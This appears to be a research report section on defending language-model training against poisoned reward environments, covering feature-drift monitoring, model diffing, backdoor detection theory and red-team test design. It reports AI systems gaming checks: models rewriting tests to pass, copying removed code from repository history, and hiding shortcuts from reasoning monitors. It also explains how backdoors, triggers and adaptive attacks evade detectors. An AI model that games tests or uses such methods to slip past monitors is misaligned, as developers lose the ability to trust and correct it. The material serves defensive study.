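A standard form can spread a flaw to every program that follows it. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, rewriting all the code in the attacker's form raised the attack success rate from 89.1% to 99.2%. Formatting rules carry a similar risk. Tran and colleagues used a formatter's style as a backdoor trigger, and a lab that required the attacker's style in all its code would set off such a backdoor constantly. They found that 68 of the 100 most popular Python repositories they examined require contributors to use formatting or linting tools.

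This objection applies mainly to canonical outputs. If a developer normalizes only the copy sent to the vendor's grader, the normalizer can't put a trigger into the model's prompts or the users' programs, because those keep their original form. The developer's own graders should still receive the original, because a normalizer could hide a fault from them.

For libraries, the extra danger depends on how varied the model's choices were before the list. In the running example, the untouched model already uses A in 99% of programs. An approved list would raise this to 100%, so a flaw in A would reach only about 1% more programs. Many real choices are just as concentrated. According to *ImportSnare* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 chose the same machine learning library in all 100 of its code completions. The objection is stronger where a model divides its choices evenly, because the list would then remove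 real variety.

Who writes the list matters more. A vendor that could add B to it would no longer need a hidden bonus, since the developer's own rule would allow B or even require it. The developer should therefore choose the libraries independently of the vendor and review them, but even a careful review has limits. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) points out that checking names against an index of existing packages doesn't catch malicious packages already in the index. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) notes that each outside library brings in further libraries that programmers mostly don't see. If a later version of A started loading B, every approved program that installed the update would also get B, but a check of the program's own imports would find only A.

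## Watching unrewarded features during training

A developer can't write a rule for every choice a model makes, but can count those choices and look for changes. The counts aren't part of the reward and serve only to warn the developer. If the share of programs that use library B starts to rise, the developer can pause the run, look for the cause, and return to a recently saved copy of the model instead of discarding the whole run.

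### Choosing features and measuring them

The developer first lists features that no grader scores, such as the libraries a program loads, its length and style, the products it names, and the tool calls an agent makes. A short script can extract most of these. The developer then runs each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) on the same prompts and compares how often each feature appears with how often it appears in the starting model's outputs.

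Counting features in the training rollouts would take almost no extra effort, but the result could be misleading. If a purchased task can be solved only with the targeted behavior, its successful rollouts will contain that behavior whether or not it has spread to other tasks. Testing the model on fixed prompts from outside the suspect environment measures the spread directly.

Comparing the trained model with the starting model shows the total drift from training. To isolate one environment's contribution, the developer can compare training runs with and without that environment, as Malka's method suggests. Two runs can also differ by chance, so several pairs would be more reliable than one.

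### Why unrewarded features change

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for this drift. Let s be 1 if an output has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the output's probability. The change in the feature's share is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two quantities over the model's outputs before the update. If 1% of programs use B and an update makes each of them 20% more likely, the covariance is 0.002 and B's share rises to 1.2%. George Price published the general form of this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

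Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a feature that can accompany reward but is not itself rewarded. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The models ended up ignoring the suggestions when they were right 10% of the time or 25% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among four options.

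The equation's estimates of the total change came within 0.033 of the measured values. But it only accounts for changes between existing checkpoints, and Soubki and colleagues say it can't forecast the rest of a run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### How many samples an alarm needs

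Because the developer sees only a sample of each model's outputs, a feature's measured share varies even when the model hasn't changed. To detect a change from share p₁ to share p₂, the developer needs about

n = [a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

samples from each checkpoint, where p̄ is the average of the two shares. Setting a to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting b to 0.84 gives an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real change.

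For a library whose share rises from 5% to 8%, the formula gives about 1,060 samples per checkpoint. But a developer who watches 1,000 features with a 5% false alarm rate for each would get about 50 false alarms at every checkpoint, even if nothing had changed. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of features. This raises a to 4.06 and the sample size to about 3,240, so watching 1,000 features takes only about three times as many samples as watching one.

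| What the developer wants to detect | Samples per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| One feature rising from 5% to 8% | 1,060 |
| The same rise, while watching 1,000 features | 3,240 |
| The same rise, while watching 1,000 features at 20 checkpoints | 4,160 |
| One feature rising from 5% to 100%, but only on the 1 prompt in 100 with a trigger | 9,000 |
| The same, with a trigger in 1 prompt in 1,000 | 830,000 |

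The last two rows show how a trigger makes the change harder to detect. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 100, a jump from 5% to 100% on those prompts raises the overall share only to 5.95%. Making the trigger ten times rarer makes the overall change ten times smaller and the required sample roughly a hundred times larger. The developer could detect the jump from a handful of outputs by sorting the prompts by whether they contain the trigger, but would have to guess what the trigger is.

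An untriggered preference for library B is much easier to detect. B starts at 1% of programs, and sampling about 770 programs per checkpoint would usually reveal a rise to 3%, long before B reached half. This assumes independent samples. A thousand programs written for the same ten prompts would provide much less information about the model's choices on other tasks.

### Comparing behavior without a list of features

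Counting works only for features that the developer thought to list. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that looks for unexpected differences between groups of agents. The tool splits the record of each agent's work into single actions, has a language model summarize each action's purpose, and places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights regions where one group has more actions than the others, and a person reads a few examples from each region.

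The tool exposed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark where agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a repository. The map highlighted a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 found the original code in the repository's history and copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. Across three tests, a reviewer who followed the tool's suggested order would have reached a confirmed case of misbehavior within four actions on average, 6 to 23 times sooner than by reading actions at random.

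A developer could use the starting model and a later checkpoint as the two groups. But Zhong and colleagues caution that many distinctive patterns are harmless and that the map is not a statistical test. Hodoscope might also miss library B, because its summaries are designed to omit task-specific details, which could include a library's name.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the written answers of two models. They gave both models 1,000 real user prompts, had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, and grouped the recurring differences into hypotheses, which they checked on 500 new prompts. When one of the models had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method detected that it gave harmful advice. This difference appeared in only 3.4% of the answer pairs, but whenever it did, the hypothesis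 pointed to the right model.

The same method failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The method detected only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers, and few prompts gave the model occasion to show it. A preference for B would likewise go unnoticed if no prompt called for a program that reads files.

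### Comparing probabilities, weights and internal features

A model's probabilities can reveal a change before it appears in the text the model generates. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a model and its earlier version on the same ordinary text, finds the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts which tokens recur. A model fine-tuned on baking documents, for example, might give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text.

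In models with many planted biases, a single pass of the method found tokens related to more than a third of the biases without any questions aimed at them, though it missed most of the biases. It also outperformed an earlier method when the researchers diluted the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much ordinary text. Finding behavior that depends on context may require reference text from that context, so a developer looking for library B should probably use code. The method needs token scores from models that share a token vocabulary, which a developer has for the checkpoints of its own run.

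In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and extract the main directions of change in each layer. They record how strongly the model's internal activity aligns with each direction while it handles ordinary prompts, then flag any prompt that produces a value outside the recorded range.

Across nine sets of backdoored models, including models poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method flagged 93 to 100% of the outputs produced with a trigger and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. It was less consistent on models trained to forget a topic, detecting between 36% and 95% of questions about that topic.

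This monitor raises an alarm when someone uses the trigger, so it could protect a deployed model even if no test contained the trigger. It is less suited to a constant preference, because if the model chooses B on ordinary prompts, the activity behind that choice becomes part of the monitor's normal range.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracks internal features through an unpoisoned GRPO run. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, some of which people can interpret. The researchers trained one autoencoder on data from the starting model and all the checkpoints together, because the components of separately trained autoencoders would not have matched. This let them follow each component across 13 checkpoints.

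Most of the change was in about ten features. The ones that grew stronger mainly concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps and the markers around mathematical expressions. When the researchers strengthened these features in the starting model, the share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The experiment helps show how features change in normal training, but it included no poisoned rewards, so we can't tell from it whether a planted behavior would be noticeable.

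A developer might also want to predict, before training begins, which features will drift. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's internal response to a dataset and add that average to the untrained model's activity while it answers test questions. On data that secretly promoted pandas, the method predicted that Qwen3-14B would name the panda as its favorite animal 25.8% of the time, up from 13.4%, and the actual rate after training was 30.0%. For Ronald Reagan, it predicted a rise from 9.4% to 22.0%, but the actual rate was 98.4%. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but the model's preference for the city almost disappeared. The researchers used supervised training on data containing only biased examples and left mixtures of clean and biased data for later work.

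### Telling harmless drift from poison

All these methods will raise false alarms during honest training. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. A developer who saw a similar rise in the use of one library might suspect an attack. Models also have strong library preferences that nobody planted, so a high share alone is not evidence of poisoning.

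A feature that starts to rise late in training deserves a closer look, because a hidden bonus in a vendor's score has more effect later, once most groups contain only correct programs. By contrast, about 86% of the strengthening of features in Du and colleagues' run happened within the first 50 steps. The internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked leveled off after three to five of 20 updates, while accuracy kept improving. But the bonus could take effect early if the vendor's tasks are easy, and some legitimate changes are slow. Du and colleagues saw genuine gains in reasoning accumulate over 2,000 further steps.

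Once an alarm has identified a feature, the developer can look for the source of the change in the reward records. If B's share is rising, the developer can compare the scores of passing programs that use B with those that use A in each environment. A consistent bonus of 0.01 would be visible from just a few programs.

If both libraries earn the same score when they pass, the developer can compare their pass rates. Programs that use B may pass more often because a vendor built the tasks that way, or because B is the better tool. The developer can't tell which from the reward records, since GRPO reinforces B in the same way in both cases. The arithmetic experiment has the same ambiguity. A vendor who wanted a model to defer to users could write prompts with mostly correct suggestions, but an honest vendor might do so by accident.

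The developer doesn't have to prove intent before acting. If one environment produces an unwanted new habit, removing that environment solves the problem whether or not the vendor intended it. Proof of intent matters more for deciding whether to trust the vendor's other environments.

### Confining a behavior to removable parameters

A monitor often recognizes only some forms of an unwanted behavior. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a monitor to control where the model stores what it learns. The researchers add two small sets of parameters, "forget" and "retain", to a frozen model. Rollouts that the monitor flags update only the forget set, while all others update both. After training, the researchers delete the forget set. The monitor doesn't change any rollout's reward, so the policy gains no reward by evading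 it.

The researchers tested the method, GRAFT, on Qwen3-8B with a number puzzle. The model had to return a solution and a copy of the test that checked it, so it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor detected only tests rewritten to pass trivially. When the researchers penalized flagged attempts in the ordinary way, the model stopped writing trivial tests. Instead, it learned to remove one of the puzzle's rules from the test, which it did in about 26% of its attempts without being detected by the monitor.

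With GRAFT, the model wrote trivial tests in up to 38% of its attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the "forget" set, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. A model trained without sorting the rollouts still cheated about 22% of the time after the same deletion, so deleting the extra parameters was not enough by itself.

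GRAFT can fail when the model learns to cheat in every rollout, because training then has no honest solutions to reinforce. It can also fail when the "forget" set learns only the detected form of cheating, because deleting the set then leaves the other forms in place. Useful skills may end up in the "forget" set too, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than an ordinary penalty. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) say in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that they tested only small models and simple monitors.

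The experiments tested GRAFT on cheating rather than on poisoned rewards. If a monitor could recognize most programs that use B, GRAFT might confine the preference for B to the removable parameters. GRAFT would not help with a feature that nobody had thought to monitor, because the monitor would flag no rollouts.

### When a monitor becomes part of the reward

A developer who finds an unwanted feature can penalize it by subtracting a multiple of the feature's score from the task reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest. This can work when the measurement is complete, as a check on imports can be, but Ward and colleagues' puzzle experiment shows how it can fail when the measurement has gaps.

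Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the incentive to evade a monitor. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.3 to the average task reward and incurs a 1-point penalty whenever the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches it half the time, the shortcut loses 0.2 on average, and training discourages it. If the monitor catches a different version only 10% of the time, that version still gains 0.2 on average, and training reinforces it. More training can then make the model better at evading the monitor. Baum argues that improving the monitor helps but leaves this incentive in place.

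A small training run at Google shows a similar effect when the pressure is applied to a model's written reasoning. Google analyzed this existing run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of such pressure (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's writing, but features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

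In a comparable run where the scoring did not have access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the first run. A developer who monitored only the reasoning in that first run would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

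## Testing defenses against attackers who know the checks

Ordinary training can lead a policy into a monitor's blind spots by accident, and an attacker who has studied the monitor can target them. A defense that stops every known attack may therefore still fail against the next one. Suppose a developer tests an alarm for library counts on ten published attacks, all designed by people who had never seen the alarm, and it catches all ten. An attacker who has seen it can still evade it by choosing a behavior it doesn't count or keeping the change just below its threshold.

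### Twelve defenses that looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses of language models with attacks adapted to each defense. The defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. None of them dealt with poisoned training. Most of the papers that introduced the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

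In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended model, and used the results to propose better ones. In one version, a language model wrote the texts and was trained on the outcomes with GRPO. Two defenses that add instructions to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, success rose from 2% to 96%. Four other defenses used a separate detector to screen text, and attacks still got past the most resistant one 71% of the time. Stacking detectors did not solve the problem either, which suggests that redundant graders may not be enough.

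Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants together broke every defense, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A defense that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against people.

These attackers could try again within minutes, whereas someone who poisons an environment usually has to wait for a training run to learn whether the attack worked. But an attacker who has the graders can check poisoned tasks against them without training a model. The attacker can also practice on small open models, as Guo and colleagues did when they selected their prompts.

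An adapted attack can also fail because the attack itself is weak. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to fool Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that disguising the malicious instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it, but they did not test this by trying the disguised attack on an unprotected agent. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

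### How researchers have tested backdoor defenses

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that researchers almost never tested defenses against attackers who knew how they worked. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defenses on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and only about 20% of the papers used the much harder ImageNet. Papers rarely included running times or how much computation the defenses needed. When Abad and colleagues repeated some of the tests with harder data and less visible triggers, the defenses did substantially worse than originally reported.

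In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a poison in supervised training data that survived eleven defenses applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. They advise developers to also audit the trained model and examine its internal activity. But the audits they tried did worse when the planted behavior depended on a trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

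These results leave open whether a better test could always detect the attack, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings it can't. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm running in reasonable (polynomial) time can distinguish the company's model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

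The first construction adds a hidden check for a digital signature to an existing model. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original is as hard as forging a signature. This hides the backdoor only from people who can query the model but can't look inside it. The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who can inspect the weights and the training data. The company training the model runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, related to those behind some modern encryption, are hard to solve.

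The second result applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to modern image classifiers by editing the weights after training. They conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but have not proved it.

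In all these constructions, the attacker controls the model's weights or the randomness of its training. An environment vendor controls neither, so the proofs don't show that a poisoned reward can be undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expected that poisoning the data would probably leave detectable traces, but they did not prove this. Their result matters more to a lab that starts from a model somebody else trained. Further training may not help such a lab, because the signature backdoor can persist through it.

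One remedy they discuss is for the company to prove that it ran the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers. This works when the customer buys only computing power, but they consider it much harder when the company also supplies expertise. A lab that buys environments is in roughly the second situation. It runs the training itself, so it doesn't need proof of that step, but it depends on the vendor's expertise for the tasks and graders.

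### Why poisoned data cannot hide a trigger in the same way

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn the rule that decides which inputs trigger it. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor with 10,000 examples, each labeled as triggered or not. If the attack works, the trained model responds to new inputs that contain the trigger and ignores the rest, so training must have taught it the rule. A defender with 10,000 labeled examples of their own could repeat the same training and learn the rule equally well. A rule too hard for the defender to learn from examples would also be too hard for the attacker to plant.

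Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. One rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. The other depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, which is much harder to learn. The table gives the range of scores across the four models after training on 10,000 triggered examples; guessing would score 50%.

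| Secret rule | Attacker's model follows the rule | Defender's model recovers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models classified 82 to 87% of their training examples correctly but could not apply the rule to new ones, so it was too difficult to be useful to the attacker. Secrecy alone did not protect the first, easier rule.

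The proof assumes that the rule reaches the model only through the labels, and that the defender can see the model's weights and everything in its input. The defender also needs representative examples of triggered and untriggered inputs, which are hard to get if the trigger is rare. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing tool to search for likely triggers and labeled them by watching the model's response. This was enough for simple rules, but more complex rules required more examples, and the method mostly failed on the most complex one. The proof also covers only recovering the rule, so a developer must first suspect a backdoor and must still remove it afterwards.

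Kaneko extends the proof to preference data, and the same reasoning probably applies to a vendor's grader that gives a bonus for library B only on triggered tasks. The bonus acts like a label, since each task either carries it or doesn't. A developer who has the grading code could produce these labels by submitting one program with A and one with B for each task and comparing the scores, but only if they think to compare A with B. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to a secret, as a vendor that writes prompts and files might do. If the model prefers B on every task, there is no trigger rule to recover.

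Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, found a similar connection between learning and defense. In their game, an attacker changes a function's behavior at a randomly chosen input, and the defender has to recognize that input when it appears. An efficient defense exists for every class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. Assuming that cryptography can hide how a program works, they proved that no efficient defense exists for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent almost any practical computation. As Kaneko points out, this attacker chooses the altered function directly, while someone who poisons training has to rely on the training to produce it.

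### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping around at some limit as a clock does, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results, which cancels u. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user can repeat this with many values of u and take the most common answer, which is almost always the right sum, without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

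For machine learning models, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results when the true answers are close to a function with a simple structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The attacker may choose the model and the input but must not control the true answers. The model must also be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of examples. If the true function is nearly linear, the defender can correct the model's answer without labeled data, and the number of queries needed does not grow with the number of input variables. The drawback is a larger error, which in the basic version grows roughly in proportion to the number of input variables.

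Coding tasks don't have this structure. Nobody knows how to combine a model's programs for random tasks into a trustworthy program for a particular one. The assumption about true answers can also fail when a vendor writes the tests or the answer key, because the vendor then partly decides what counts as correct.

Their definition of a backdoor fits poisoned rewards better than their method does. They define a backdoor as any procedure that picks, with bad intent, one of the many functions that are accurate enough. A preference for library B is such a choice within the acceptance set. They generally remedy this by replacing the attacker's choice with a standard one that the defender makes independently. An approved library list does this crudely.

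### A fair test for environment defenses

None of these theorems shows how well a defense against poisoned rewards will work, so researchers have to test it. Forethought proposes testing in rounds, with one team attacking and another defending. The defenders first choose their methods and freeze them. The attackers then get more and more power until they succeed. At first they can add large amounts of poison at any stage, and later they can also practice against the frozen defense and access the model partway through training. The attack then stays fixed while the defenders improve their methods, and the cycle starts again.

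The table adapts this to library B, with illustrative numbers.

| Part of the test | Setting |
|---|---|
| Order | The developer fixes the defense before the attackers design the poison |
| Attackers' knowledge | Every grader, the defense's code and its alarm thresholds |
| Poison budget | 200 tasks, at most 2% of the training set, and ten practice runs |
| Graders | All of them accept the poisoned model's programs as often as a clean model's |
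| Attackers' goal | B in at least 20% of programs for tasks from other sources, up from 1% |
| Clean control | The same training and defense, with the poison taken out of the 200 tasks |
| Results | Attack success, false alarms, lost task accuracy, and added time and computing cost |

The budget should specify both the number and the share of poisoned prompts, because in some attacks, such as the one by Guo and colleagues, a fixed number works about equally well in small and large training sets. It should cover files and tools as well as scores, since the simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues did not change any rewards. Requiring the poison to pass every grader keeps the defense from getting credit for poison that the existing graders would have rejected.

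Researchers should report the success rate of the most successful attack as well as the average, because an attacker who knows that a defense completely stops nine of ten designs will use the tenth. They should also run each new attack without the defense to make sure it works, a step missing from the Progent experiment. Once the defenders have adjusted to an attack, it no longer counts as new, so the next round needs a new design, preferably from people who did not work on the defense and with a target other than library B.

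### Why the test needs a clean control

A defense can lower a model's accuracy whether or not there is any poison to remove. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured this for image classifiers by applying each defense to a poisoned model and to a twin that went through the same training without acquiring a backdoor. Seven of eight defenses lowered the clean twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. Fine-tuning lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 2.10 points but the twin's by only 0.13. Testing only the poisoned model would not have shown how much of each loss a clean model would also suffer.

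The control also guards against accidents in the setup. For some attacks, a popular benchmark left out the usual final phase of training, in which a model learns in smaller and smaller steps. A group of defenses based on fine-tuning then seemed to improve the model, because they finished its training. When Xu and colleagues changed only the setting that had left out this phase, the effect on clean twins for one attack went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78.

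For an environment defense, the clean control also measures false alarms. In one audit from *Phantom Transfer*, a language model flagged a poisoned model as suspicious in every evaluation, but it also flagged a clean one in 30% of evaluations. Measuring a low false alarm rate takes many clean runs. If a defense raises no alarm in 20 of them, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without an alarm. Using small models makes this more practical, but researchers then have to check that the results carry over to larger ones.

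### Secret checks and random checks

Keeping the checks secret can make adaptive attacks harder, but how much it helps varies between defenses. Nasr and colleagues tested this with MELON, which runs an agent a second time with a hidden substitute request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy offered little protection. Secrecy helped much more in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, where a model cheated far more successfully once it could see the graders' code. A test should therefore measure the defense both while the checks are secret and after they leak, since the difference shows how much protection the developer would lose if someone stole the code.

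Random selection is safer than a secret method, because the developer can publish the method and keep only the choice of tasks secret. Reading 100 randomly chosen tasks would probably have exposed the poison that Guo and colleagues planted. That chance stays the same if the attacker knows the reviewer will read 100 tasks but can't predict which ones. If the list leaks before delivery, the attacker can keep the poison out of those tasks, and the chance falls to zero. The developer can prevent this by choosing the tasks after the vendor delivers the environment. If a list does leak, the developer can restore the protection by choosing new tasks at random, without having to invent a new method.

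Selecting checks at random works only if the checks can detect the poison. Functional tests would never expose library B, even if they were kept secret. Adding random noise to a model's inputs has a similar limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that it can neutralize some backdoors, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

The developer's decisions can also reveal information about secret checks, since a vendor who learns which environments were rejected can change them and try again. If a check catches a poisoned environment 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 89%. Narisetty and colleagues cite a real example from prompt injection, in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.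 Developers can limit the number of submissions, give no reasons for a rejection, and investigate a vendor after the first serious finding. A fair test should give the attackers the same number of attempts and the same feedback as a real vendor.

### How close published studies come

No published study of poisoned rewards appears to meet this standard. Guo and colleagues come close in some ways. They used a small, fixed number of poisoned prompts, did not tamper with the grader, and compared the results with those of clean training. But they did not redesign the attack to evade the existing defenses they tested, and a grader for harm would have rejected the behavior they planted. The *Insider Training* experiment planted a preference through rewards, but its defenses only filtered the prompts.

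The strongest tests of defenses come from supervised training. The CodeScan paper tests its defense against attackers who adapt to it and reports false alarms and running time, but its poisoned models learned from written examples, not from their own attempts scored by a grader. Draganov, Dur and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning either, but they included clean controls, measured false alarms, and gave some of their filters a full description of the attack. This reverses the usual adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defense.

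Cost alone probably doesn't explain the lack of such tests. The *Insider Training* attack took only a short training run on a medium-sized model, so a small research group could probably afford several rounds of attack and defense at that scale. The main expense would be measuring a false alarm rate below 1%.
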